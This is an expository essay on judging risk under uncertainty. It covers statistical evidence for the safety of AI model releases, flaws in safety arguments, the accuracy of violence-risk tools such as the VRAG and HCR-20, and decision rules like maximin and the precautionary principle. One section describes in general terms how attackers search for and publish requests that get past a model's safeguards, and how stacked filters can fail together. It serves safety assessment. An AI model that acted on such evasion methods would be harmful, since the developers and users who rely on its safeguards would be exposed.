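A developer's record of safe releases is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If someone starts with no knowledge of a development method and sees it succeed *n* times out of *n*, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), according to Littlewood and Strigini. After eight safe releases, the expected chance that the ninth will be safe is therefore 90 percent. This estimate assumes that the ninth release resembles the first eight, but developers release new models largely because the new ones can do things the old ones could not.

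Records also need enough detail to show which failures were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a monitor that decides whether to overrule a car's driving software. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, it intervenes needlessly twice and misses a hazard twice. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show how many were missed hazards. They find that assessors who try to use such coarse data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The same problem arises with a misuse filter on an AI model if its log does not separate needless refusals from harmful answers.

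### When somebody is looking for the failure

The 3/*n* rule applies only if the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions of real use. If the trials resemble one another, 300 of them may contain no more information than 30 independent ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when the other evidence is weak and the tests may be correlated, a cautious assessor's confidence can eventually fall as clean trials accumulate. This happens because the assessor can read a long run of passes as a sign that the system is not quite good enough.

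The conditions under which a record was made matter just as much. Twenty years without violence in prison would put an upper bound of about 14 percent a year on a man's rate of violence. That is already a weak claim, and it would apply only to life in prison.

For AI models the main difficulty is that some users want the failure to happen. Suppose one of a billion possible requests gets past a model's safeguards. Users who choose requests at random will find it on average once in a billion uses, and the total chance over a million uses is 0.1 percent, as required. But an attacker who could rule out half of the remaining requests after each reply would find it in about 30 attempts. An attacker learns less than that from real replies, but any useful feedback makes his later attempts more likely to succeed than his earlier ones. Once he has found the request he can repeat it and publish it,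 and for everyone who copies it the failure rate is close to 100 percent.

No number of ordinary requests can rule out a failure that an attacker could cause. Littlewood and Strigini observed that failures in conventional software come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, and attackers look for these combinations. A better test would count a whole campaign by a skilled attacker as one trial. If 300 separately recruited teams with the same time and tools all failed, the 3/*n* rule would suggest that fewer than 1 percent of such teams would succeed. This test would be expensive, and its result would not cover teams with more time or with a method invented later.

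Developers can add a second safeguard, such as a filter that checks the model's answers. If each safeguard misses one attack in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss only one in a million. If the same unusual phrasing defeats both, the figure could be as high as one in 1,000. Safety engineers once hoped to get very reliable systems by having separate teams write several versions of a program. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 versions and a million inputs, as Butler and Finelli recount, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing may not reveal this problem. In Butler and Finelli's example, shared failures occur once in ten million hours, about a thousand times more often than independence would imply, but none would probably occur in a test lasting 100 years.

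### When the argument itself may be wrong

All these calculations give the risk on the assumption that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the possibility that it is not. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

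The overall risk is the risk if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if it is flawed times the chance that it is flawed. A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the risk if the argument is sound.

Take the developer with three billion clean trials, and suppose that its safety argument puts the chance of a grave failure over a million uses at 0.1 percent. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance that the argument has a serious flaw, perhaps because the testers overlooked a type of misuse, and that a grave failure would then have a probability of 10 percent. The total is

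0.001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00595

or about 0.6 percent. More than four-fifths of this comes from the flawed case. If releasing a harmless model gains 10 and a grave failure loses 5,000, the cut-off for release is about 0.2 percent, so the developer should release on the report's own figure and withhold on the full one. Running a thousand times as many trials would lower the total only to 0.5 percent. Halving the chance of a flaw would lower it to about 0.35 percent, so the developer would do better to pay for checks on the argument than for more trials.

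Serious flaws in scientific work are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 percent of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never meet the standard for retraction. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

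Some people have feared that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One influential analysis put the risk of a runaway conversion of matter at a collider in Brookhaven below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would make the chance of a flaw about 0.3 percent, far larger than the risk it calculated. It was in fact flawed, because it relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural bombardment by cosmic rays, and if the Earth had not survived, nobody would be alive to observe that. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this only after the collider had run for five years. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist later spoke of a probability below 10^−40 for a disaster at a larger collider. If there were a one in a million chance that the reasoning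 was flawed, and a one in a million chance of disaster if it was, that possibility alone would add a risk of 10^−12, which is 10^28 times as large as 10^−40.

One objection is that a flaw in the argument could equally mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks, but reply that when the stated risk is already close to zero, almost any correction raises it. Another objection is that no argument is certain, so the formula would rule out every action. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are flawed, and that when an action has no plausible way of causing a disaster, as with dropping a pencil, not acting seems just as likely to cause one.

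Ord and colleagues admit that P(*X* | not *A*), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is the most difficult term to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the collider analysis, their new bound was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the old one. A flaw in the case for releasing a model with strong hacking skills should worry us more, because people already attack computer networks and it is easy to see how the flaw could lead to harm. But there is no agreed estimate of how likely that harm is. If the 10 percent in the example could be anything from 1 to 50 percent, the total risk runs from about 0.15 to 2.6 percent, a range that includes the cut-off of 0.2 percent.

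## How well violence by individuals can be predicted

Courts and hospitals have released many thousands of people after assessing them, and researchers have counted how many went on to hurt someone. AI developers have no comparable record to show how often a flawed safety argument ends in catastrophe. The assessments of people predict violence better than chance, but when the violence is rare, most of those judged dangerous would not have committed it.

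### Three ways to reach a rating

In unaided clinical judgement, a psychiatrist or psychologist reads the file, usually interviews the person and gives an opinion. Clinicians have no set rules for which facts to consider or how much weight to give each, so two of them can reach opposite ratings from the same file without either making an identifiable mistake. Parole boards in the 1950s and 1960s relied on such opinions to decide when many indeterminate sentences should end (van Ginneken, 2019, *The Use of Risk Assessment in Sentencing*).

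An actuarial scale estimates risk by adding up points instead of relying on opinion. Its designers study people whose later conduct they know, look for facts that separate those who reoffended from those who did not, and give each fact a number of points. An assessor adds up a new person's points and looks up how often people with similar totals reoffended. Static-99, a scale for sexual offenders since revised as Static-99R, uses ten items, including age, past offences and type of victim. A total of 6 or more out of 12 means high risk. In the first validation study, 59 percent of the offenders in that band committed further violence within 15 years.

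The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) uses 12 items to sort people into nine bands of risk. Its designers built it from the records of 618 patients released from a maximum-security hospital in Ontario. Over ten years, 8 percent of people in the second-lowest band and 55 percent in the third-highest were violent again. So were all nine people in the top band, but nine people are too few to show that everyone with such a score will be violent again.

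Structured professional judgement combines elements of unaided clinical judgement and actuarial scoring. The best-known example is the HCR-20, which lists 20 factors from a person's history, his present mental state and how others will manage his risk. The assessor scores each factor according to a manual, then weighs the factors and rates the person as low, moderate or high risk. The total score does not determine the rating.

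Prisons and probation services in England and Wales use the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which van Ginneken groups with a 54-item North American inventory. Such inventories combine fixed facts, such as past convictions, with things that can change, such as drug use, work and companions. The changeable items matter for release because a prisoner can hardly lower a score that depends only on his past. However, assessors score fixed facts more consistently, and those facts predict better, so a board that wants to reward change has to rely on weaker evidence.

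### Why most people flagged would not offend

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 prisoners would commit a grave offence if released, and that a tool correctly classifies 80 percent of those who would and 80 percent of those who would not. It flags 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 190 of the other 950. So 40 of the 230 people it flags, or 17 percent, would offend. This share is the tool's positive predictive value.

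If only 5 of the 1,000 would offend, the same tool flags 4 of them and 199 of the other 995. The positive predictive value drops to 2 percent, although the tool is exactly as accurate as before. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of offenders that the tool flags (its sensitivity) and *c* the share of non-offenders that it clears (its specificity), then

positive predictive value = *sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)]

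For at least half of the people a tool flags to be people who would offend, its accuracy must be at least 1 minus the base rate, assuming its sensitivity and specificity are equal. A base rate of 5 percent requires 95 percent accuracy, and a base rate of 0.5 percent requires 99.5 percent.

Whether 17 percent is high enough to justify detention depends on the payoffs. It is above the 9 percent cut-off in the earlier example about models, but below the 33 percent cut-off that resulted from counting a harmless prisoner's lost liberty as −40. A probability of 2 percent is below both, so when the base rate is that low, the tool's flag could not change a board's decision under either cut-off.

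The same tool is much better at finding people who are safe. If 50 people in 1,000 would offend, it clears 770, of whom 10 (1.3 percent) would offend. But 95 percent of the whole group would not offend anyway, so a tool can look impressive here even if it does little better than clearing everyone.

### What happened when a court freed the "dangerous"

In 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied Johnnie Baxstrom equal protection of the law through the procedure it used to keep him in a hospital for mentally ill prisoners after his sentence expired. The state then had to move nearly 1,000 patients from its two hospitals for the criminally insane to ordinary mental hospitals. Each had been certified as mentally ill and dangerous by two psychiatrists. The sociologist Steadman, whose team followed 967 of them for four and a half years, notes that they had ranked among the most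 dangerous mental patients.

*The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) reports where the patients were after four years. About half were still in civil hospitals, 27 percent were living in the community and 14 percent had died. Only 3 percent were in a prison or back in a hospital for the criminally insane. That figure makes the patients look safer than they were, because many never had the chance to offend in the community.

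A sample of 98 patients who did return to the community gives a better test. Steadman and his colleague Joseph Cocozza examined the incidents that had led to an arrest or a return to hospital, and counted only violence against people. Fourteen of the 98 had been violent. They then looked for facts that would have identified these 14. Two worked well together: being under 50 and scoring at least 5 on a 15-point scale of criminal history.

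| | Violent | Not violent |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 and scoring 5 or more | 11 | 25 |
| All others | 3 | 59 |

The rule catches 79 percent of the violent patients and clears 70 percent of the rest, which is not far from the accuracy of the imaginary tool. Yet 25 of the 36 people it flags are false positives. The rule makes 28 errors in total, while predicting that none of the 98 patients would be violent would produce only 14. These totals give equal weight to false positives and missed violent patients. If missing a violent patient is more than about 2.3 times as bad as detaining a harmless one, the rule does better than predicting no violence.

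The rule would probably do worse on other people, because the researchers chose both the facts and the cutoffs to fit these 98. The patients were also unusual in that they were middle-aged, had spent an average of 14 years in institutions, and had been selected for release by hospital staff. The follow-up shows that the state had greatly overestimated the danger from this group, but we can't infer from it how well psychiatrists would judge a violent man of 25.

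Other follow-up studies had similar results, and Cocozza and Steadman (1976), in *Failure of Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerousness*, used the courts' standards of proof to assess the evidence that psychiatrists could not predict dangerousness accurately. The American Psychiatric Association came to agree. It told the Supreme Court in a 1982 brief that long-term predictions were wrong at least two times in three, even under the best conditions (quoted in Prison Legal News, *Psychiatry Can't Predict Violent Behavior*).

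In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Thomas Barefoot, whom a Texas jury had convicted of capital murder. Before he could be sentenced to death, the jury had to consider whether there was a probability that he would commit further violence and remain a continuing threat to society. The prosecution called two psychiatrists, neither of whom had examined him. It described a hypothetical man who matched the evidence, and both psychiatrists testified that such a man would remain dangerous.

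Barefoot argued that psychiatrists were not competent to predict whether a person would be violent. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument, partly because accepting it would cast doubt on predictions the law relies on in many other settings. The Court also held that experts could answer hypothetical questions without meeting the defendant, and that the defence could expose any unreliability by challenging the testimony. Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, calls the ruling the most heavily criticised criminal procedure decision in modern history.

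The ruling concerned what a jury may hear, and it did not establish that the predictions were accurate. But the association's figure did not show that they were worthless. Being wrong two times in three means a positive predictive value of one in three, close to the 31 percent of the Baxstrom rule, which was more than double the base rate of 14 percent. Such a prediction gives a jury some information, but a confident expert makes violence sound likely when, by the profession's own figures, it would usually not follow. Cross-examination can weaken an expert's confidence, but jurors would also need the base rate to know what his opinion is worth.

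Excluding the testimony would not have ended prediction, because bail and parole decisions also depend on it, even when nobody says so. Miller and Morris (1987), in *Predictions of Dangerousness*, add that short-term predictions made in a crisis are much more reliable than long-term ones. A clinician who sees an angry man threatening his wife is judging what may happen that night, while a parole board has to judge what a prisoner will do over years, in circumstances that do not yet exist.

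### What the structured tools achieve

Structured tools were meant to do better than unaided opinion. In *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) measured how well the tools predict, though they did not compare them with unaided opinion. They collected studies that had checked nine widely used tools, including the VRAG, Static-99 and the HCR-20, against later offending. Because studies had drawn the line between low and high risk in different places, they asked the original researchers for figures based on the cut-offs in the manuals. The data covered 24,847 people in 13 countries, of whom 24 percent offended over an average of about four years.

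In one review of tools that predict violence, people rated moderate or high risk counted as flagged, and everyone else as cleared. The tools flagged 92 percent of those who went on to be violent, but cleared only 36 percent of those who did not. In the median sample, 41 percent of flagged people were violent and 91 percent of cleared people were not. The review calculated that two people would have to be detained to prevent one from offending. A 2001 review put the number at six, with a fairly similar base rate of violence, so the figure depends on which tools and settings a review includes.

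The 41 percent also reflects a high base rate, since about 32 percent of people in the median sample were violent. The table shows what the same sensitivity and specificity would produce among 1,000 people at other base rates.

| Would be violent | Flagged | Flagged and violent | Positive predictive value | Cleared but violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 730 | 294 | 40% | 26 |
| 120 | 674 | 110 | 16% | 10 |
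| 50 | 654 | 46 | 7% | 4 |
| 5 | 641 | 5 | 0.7% | fewer than 1 |

The row for 120 is realistic for patients discharged from secure hospitals. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 12 percent of them are convicted of a new violent offence within two years. The lower rows are more relevant to decisions about grave harm, because "violence" in these studies can include threats and minor assaults. Flagging only people rated high risk reduces false positives but misses more of those who go on to be violent.

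Fazel and colleagues concluded that the tools are good at screening out people at low risk and that no court or parole board should decide on a tool's result alone. They also found that actuarial scales did no better than structured professional judgement. Earlier reviews had favoured the scales, so the choice between the two methods is less settled than advocates of either tend to suggest. Both are more transparent than unaided opinion, which helps a prisoner who wants to dispute his rating.

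Unequal base rates also cause disputes about fairness. Van Ginneken describes the controversy over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. Journalists at ProPublica found that it produced more false positives among black defendants and more false negatives among white ones, although its overall accuracy was the same for both. Other researchers replied that it was fair by other measures. Both sides can be right when base rates differ. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend and 200 of 1,000 in another, and a tool flags 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group. If 60 percent of the people it flags in each group reoffend, it wrongly flags 160 of the 600 harmless people in the first group, or 27 percent, but only 80 of the 800 in the second, or 10 percent. If part of the difference in recorded reoffending comes from where the police make arrests, harmless people in the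 more heavily policed group are wrongly flagged more often as a result.

### Why a good area under the curve is not enough

Most studies summarize accuracy with one number, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of offenders correctly flagged against the share of non-offenders wrongly flagged at each cut-off score. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen offender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-offender, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

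The imaginary tool that correctly classifies 80 percent of people who would offend and 80 percent of those who would not has an AUC of 0.80. When one person from each group is compared, the tool flags only the offender in 64 percent of pairs. It gives both people the same rating in another 32 percent, and these ties count as half, which adds 16 points. The AUC does not depend on how many people would offend, because each comparison takes one person from each group. But a parole board sees many more non-offenders than offenders, so with the same AUC, the positive predictive value is 17 percent if 50 people in 1,000 would offend and 2 percent if 5 would.

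Real tools score lower than 0.80. Fazel and colleagues found a median of 0.72 for violence. They point out that risk scores for heart disease do about as well, but a false positive for heart disease does not keep anyone in detention. Ogonah and colleagues pooled independent tests of at least 100 patients each and got 0.69 for both the HCR-20 and the VRAG. Static-99 scored 0.64 for violent reoffending, with a 95 percent interval from 0.53, hardly better than chance, to 0.73.

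The AUC also measures only ranking. If a tool doubled everyone's estimated risk, its AUC would stay the same, but a board comparing the estimates with a cut-off would detain many more people. The board needs calibrated estimates, meaning that about 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent risk do offend. Only one of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed reported calibration, which is partly why they judged 49 to be at high risk of bias. The tools rank people moderately well, but little published evidence shows that their probabilities are right. More recently, *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications*, the plan for a review of AI in psychiatric risk assessment, noted growing recognition that existing tools have limited accuracy.

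### Whether a group's rate says anything about one person

A man in the VRAG's third-highest band belongs to a group of whom 55 percent were violent again. The psychologists Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, defended their attack on the step from that number to the man himself. They had begun from a standard formula, Wilson's, for the margin of error around a proportion *p* observed in *n* people:

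[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence

With the 74 people in the band, the formula gives a range of 44 to 66 percent for the group. Setting *n* to 1 gives a range for one man of 7 to 96 percent. The ranges for individuals in different bands overlapped almost completely, and the paper concluded that the scores were close to meaningless for individuals. It acknowledged that this use of the formula was improvised, but said that it gave results similar to those of more sophisticated methods.

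Mossman and Sellke argue in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'* (2007) that the formula used in this calculation has no meaning when *n* is 1. The formula describes what we can learn from a sample, and in a sample of one person the proportion who reoffend must be either 0 or 100 percent.

An example from Hart and colleagues' own work shows the problem. A player wins if a card drawn from a full deck is not a diamond. His chance is 75 percent, but their method gives a range of 12 to 99 percent for a single draw. The player cannot be sure of winning, but he knows his chance exactly and would be right to take an even bet. The wide range only reflects the fact that one draw has one outcome. *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (Mossman, 2015) makes the same point more generally, arguing that people constantly use records of past groups to judge new cases and that probability is the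 tool for doing so.

Hart and colleagues have a better argument that does not need the formula, which is that people in one band differ in ways that 12 items do not record. A band with a rate of 50 percent might contain only people with a 50 percent risk, or equal numbers of people at 10 percent and 90 percent. For a board that cannot tell them apart, 50 percent is the right figure in both cases. But in the mixed band, more information about the man could change the decision, so the board has good reason to look further before it uses the group's rate.

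The rate may also come from the wrong group. The VRAG's numbers describe patients from one Canadian hospital, and an English prisoner decades later may belong to a population with a different base rate. *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* (Singh, Fazel and colleagues) finds that the actual rates of violence among people rated high risk are uncertain and that many studies do not report them. This uncertainty is a stronger reason for caution than the supposed margin of 7 to 96 percent. The group's range of 44 to 66 percent is entirely above a cut-off of 33 percent, so it would be enough for the board to decide if it applied to the man, but that is difficult to show.

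A letter defending the scales, also entitled *Authors' reply*, warns that giving them up would make decisions less accurate, leading to more harm to victims and more needless detention. That depends on what replaces them. Unaided opinion is probably less accurate than the scales, but the findings of Fazel and colleagues suggest that structured professional judgement need not be.

### The outcomes nobody sees

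All these figures come from people who were released, because nobody can find out whether a detained person would have offended. Suppose the board detains all 230 people flagged in the first example and releases the other 770, of whom 10 offend. The board can't tell from its records how many of the detained people would have offended, so the base rate for the whole group could be anything from 1 to 24 percent.

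The board can see only the 10 false negatives. Suppose it responds by lowering the tool's cut-off, so that the tool catches 48 of the 50 offenders but flags 475 harmless people instead of 190. The board's records would then show 2 errors instead of 10, even though it would be holding two and a half times as many harmless people.

Studies of the tools have a milder form of the same gap. A board may release a high-scoring man because it has noticed something reassuring that the tool does not measure. If the board is right, the high-scoring men it releases are safer than those it keeps, so a study of the released men will understate how well the tool identifies danger. Treatment or close supervision after release can have the same effect by preventing violence the tool predicted. Fazel and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing studies that followed people forward with studies that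 worked back from old records. They found no difference but called for clinical trials to settle the question.

Official records also miss some violence. Of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed, 47 measured violence by new offences in official records, and only three asked patients or people who knew them. Seven of the 14 violent Baxstrom patients had returned to hospital without an arrest, so police records alone would have missed them. Some apparent false positives are therefore people whose violence never led to a court case.

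Parole boards also observe prisoners in custody to judge their risk, but long detention can distort what they see. The Group of 'Psy' Professionals' *Submission to the Justice Select Inquiry into the IPP Sentence* draws on the experience of fifty psychologists, psychiatrists and psychotherapists who had worked with people serving sentences of imprisonment for public protection (IPP). In their experience, having no release date makes prisoners anxious, hopeless and less willing to speak honestly to the people assessing them. They say the resulting distress also makes real signs of risk harder to detect. This testimony does not measure how much accuracy is lost, but it comes from professionals whose assessments parole hearings treat as key evidence.

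The better remedy is to observe people who would usually have been kept inside. The Baxstrom ruling accidentally made this possible because it moved patients whether or not the state thought them safe. Comparing strict and lenient decision makers can provide similar evidence. For example, two parole panels might each be randomly assigned 1,000 prisoners. The strict panel releases 750, of whom 10 offend, and the lenient one releases 850, of whom 26 offend. The lenient panel therefore releases 100 more people, and 16 more offend. If it would also release everyone the strict panel would, about 16 percent of the prisoners on whom the panels disagree would offend if released. The comparison gives no estimate for the 150 prisoners whom both panels would keep.

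## Choosing without a trusted probability

Developers and parole boards have to decide even when neither tests nor records give them a probability they can trust. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, which often lead to different decisions.

The earlier example had only two options, full release and withholding, and the choice depended on whether the probability of danger was above or below 9 percent. Suppose the decision maker can also restrict release, for example to selected users, which gives up some of the benefit but prevents most of the harm.

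| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | +10 | −100 |
| Restricted release | +7 | −4 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

### Rules that use no probability

Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −100, −4 and 0, so maximin favours withholding. The rule needs only a ranking of outcomes, so it can be used when nobody can put a number on a catastrophe. But this also means that the size of a gain has no effect. Maximin would still favour withholding if restricted release could gain 7,000 and lose only 0.01.

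Minimax regret takes missed benefits into account. An option's regret is how far its payoff falls below the best payoff available in the same circumstances. If the system is harmless, full release is best, so restricted release has a regret of 3 and withholding has a regret of 10. If the system is dangerous, withholding is best, so restricted release has a regret of 4 and full release has a regret of 100. The decision maker picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is restricted release, whose largest regret is 4, compared with 10 for withholding and 100 for full release.

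People who want to be cautious disagree about which of these rules to follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and scientists disagree about why. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, be unnecessary or be useless, and in every case it would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson counts the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. The worst outcome is −17 for treatment, because the lake may die anyway, and −12 for doing nothing, so maximin favours doing nothing. But the largest regret is 5 for treatment and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favours treatment. Hansson thinks doing nothing is the precautionary choice, but Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret as a rule of precaution because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

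A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz is a compromise between optimism and pessimism. The decision maker gives a weight *α* to the best outcome of each option and 1 − *α* to the worst:

- Full release: 10*α* − 100(1 − *α*) = 110*α* − 100
- Restricted release: 7*α* − 4(1 − *α*) = 11*α* − 4
- Withhold: 0

Restricting is better than withholding once *α* exceeds 4/11, or about 0.36. Full release is better than restricting only when *α* exceeds 96/99, or about 0.97. Both kinds of release have their best outcome when the system is harmless, so *α* works exactly like a probability that it is harmless. A decision maker without a defensible probability therefore has to justify a choice of *α*, which reflects temperament rather than evidence.

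### Rules for a range of probabilities

The evidence usually rules out some probabilities, even when it does not support a single number. If the probability of danger, *p*, is again anywhere from 1 to 30 percent, the expected value of full release falls from 8.9 to −23 as *p* rises. The expected value of restricted release, 7 − 11*p*, falls only from 6.9 to 3.7, and the value of withholding stays at 0.

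A cautious decision maker can choose the option with the highest minimum expected value, a rule theorists call Γ-maximin. Here that option is restricted release, with a minimum of 3.7. An optimist who compared the maximum expected values would choose full release, at 8.9. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares both rules and several others on one numerical example.

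The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive test, E-admissibility, which an option passes if at least one probability in the range makes it the best option. Full release is best below about 3 percent and restricted release from there to 30 percent, so the test permits either. It forbids withholding, which is not best anywhere in the range. Levi accepted that the test can permit more than one option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) quotes him as writing that a rational person may recognise more than one ranking of the options as permissible. Someone who must act could choose between the two permitted options by comparing their worst cases, which favours restricted release.

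Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast Γ-maximin and E-admissibility with maximality, which rejects an option only if some other option beats it at every probability in the range. All three rules reject such an option. Restricted release beats withholding at every probability from 1 to 30 percent, so all three exclude withholding, the option that maximin selects because it ignores probability. Even a poor estimate is therefore worth having, since knowing only that the probability of danger is at most 30 percent is enough to rule out withholding.

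### What a good middle option can do

Restricted release has a higher expected value than full release when *p* is above 3/99 (about 3 percent), and a higher one than withholding when *p* is below 7/11 (about 64 percent), so it is the best option between those values. When the only options were full release and withholding, the decision maker had to know whether *p* was above or below 9 percent, but with restricted release available, an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 20 without changing the decision. A developer in this position may gain more from designing better restrictions than from another round of tests.

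This works only if the restriction removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. At a probability of 10/110, full release and withholding are both worth zero, so a middle option must be worth more than zero there to be best anywhere. If it gains *r* when the system is harmless and loses *s* when it is dangerous, the condition is

*r*/10 > *s*/100

The restriction in the table keeps 70 percent of the benefit and 4 percent of the harm. A poorly designed restriction with payoffs of +4 and −50 would keep 40 percent of the benefit and half of the harm, and would not be the best option at any probability of danger. Maximality would still allow it if the alternatives were full release and withholding, because full release is better only when that probability is below 11 percent, and withholding is better only when it is above 7 percent. Levi's test rejects it, which is a reason to prefer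 his test.

Restricted release can also be much less useful if the restrictions work less well than expected. If users found ways around them and the loss was 40 instead of 4, restricted release would be best only at probabilities of about 5 to 15 percent. A decision maker who chooses it because the system's danger is uncertain therefore still has to judge how well the restrictions will work, which may be uncertain too. Restricted release is no longer possible once a developer has published a model's weights.

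### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle holds that uncertainty about a serious threat should not stop us from guarding against it. Under the environmental version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle does not specify what a developer or a parole board should do, so some philosophers have proposed maximin as the decision rule behind it.

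The economist John Harsanyi attacked maximin in 1975 with the example of a New Yorker who can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job he has to fly there, and the plane might crash. Under maximin he must stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids this result by limiting maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls. The first three are that the decision maker has no reliable probabilities, cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and would risk an unacceptable outcome by choosing any other option. The New Yorker does not meet the first two, because he knows roughly how safe flying is and cares a good deal about the better job. The fourth condition is that the threat must be realistic, and Hopster finds that all scholars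 of the principle seem to agree on this. Without it, anyone could block any option, including the precaution itself, by imagining a disaster it might cause.

In the release example, these conditions may support using maximin to reject full release, if −100 stands for grave harm. They do not support using it to reject restricted release, because that option can lose only 4 and its gain of 7 matters to its users. Gardiner's rule is therefore a reason to exclude full release, but not to withhold.

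Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Suppose full release would gain only 0.1 but could lose 100, and the only alternative is withholding. Maximin and minimax regret both favour withholding, and so does expected value if the probability of danger is above 0.1 percent. Because the rules agree, the case does not help us choose between them when caution would mean giving up a large benefit. *There is no core to precaution* argues more broadly that no single rule or formula can capture precaution.

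Steel's version of the precautionary principle starts from the premise that uncertainty is no reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. Anyone applying it must then specify how much evidence is enough, what harm counts and what precaution to take. The precaution must also be proportional, which Steel defines as consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the standard used to justify it does not also forbid it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

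Suppose a developer adopts the standard "do not take an action if nobody can rule out that it will lead to grave harm". This forbids releasing Astra. It also forbids withholding Astra, because attackers might use another model against companies that Astra could have helped to defend. The standard therefore fails the consistency test. Steel's remedy, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to set a safety target and then look for the weakest evidence requirement that gives consistent advice. If there were scientific evidence of grave harm from release and only speculation about harm from withholding, a requirement of "some scientific evidence" would pass the test. If a possible loss of 4 is within the safety target, restricted release would then be more efficient than withholding, because it gives up a benefit of 3 instead of 10.

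The consistency test responds to Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), which argued that strong forms of the principle forbid every possible step, including doing nothing, because each creates some risk. In his view, people overlook this because they mind losses more than missed gains, focus on dangers that come easily to mind and neglect the side effects of regulation. Defenders reply that most versions of the principle apply only to severe threats, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. This reply is sound but incomplete. Steel points out that a minimum standard of evidence does not remove the problem, because the harms of a precaution may meet that standard too.

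Sunstein's objection matters particularly for prisoners. If holding a harmless person counts as −40, as in the earlier example, and the other payoffs stay the same, the worst outcomes are −100 for full release, −4 for restricted release and −40 for detention. Maximin then selects restricted release, so a board that thinks it requires detention has not counted the prisoner's loss.

Steel also uses historical evidence to argue for precaution. He finds that delay in responding to emerging threats has often led to serious and lasting harm, whereas supposedly excessive precautions, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin, were mostly limited and fairly easy to reverse. But twenty years in custody are neither limited nor reversible, so this record gives little support to detaining people as a precaution.

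Sunstein has become somewhat more sympathetic to worst-case reasoning. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but finds it attractive in some conditions, such as when nobody can assign probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, he adds that AI may raise problems of this kind. He still sees a difficulty when removing a danger would also remove very large gains, and that is usual with a powerful model.

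### How new options and new evidence cause trouble

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. Suppose the developer could also keep the model in-house and use it in an urgent programme to repair public software. If the model is dangerous, it is good at finding flaws and the programme gains 8. If it is harmless, it finds few and the programme loses 20.

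| | Regret if harmless | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 108 | 108 |
| Restricted release | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Withhold | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Crash programme | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The rule now favours withholding over restricting, although the payoffs of both are unchanged and the developer rejects the crash programme. One can reply that regret naturally depends on what else a person could have done. But whoever draws up the list of options could steer the decision by choosing what to include.

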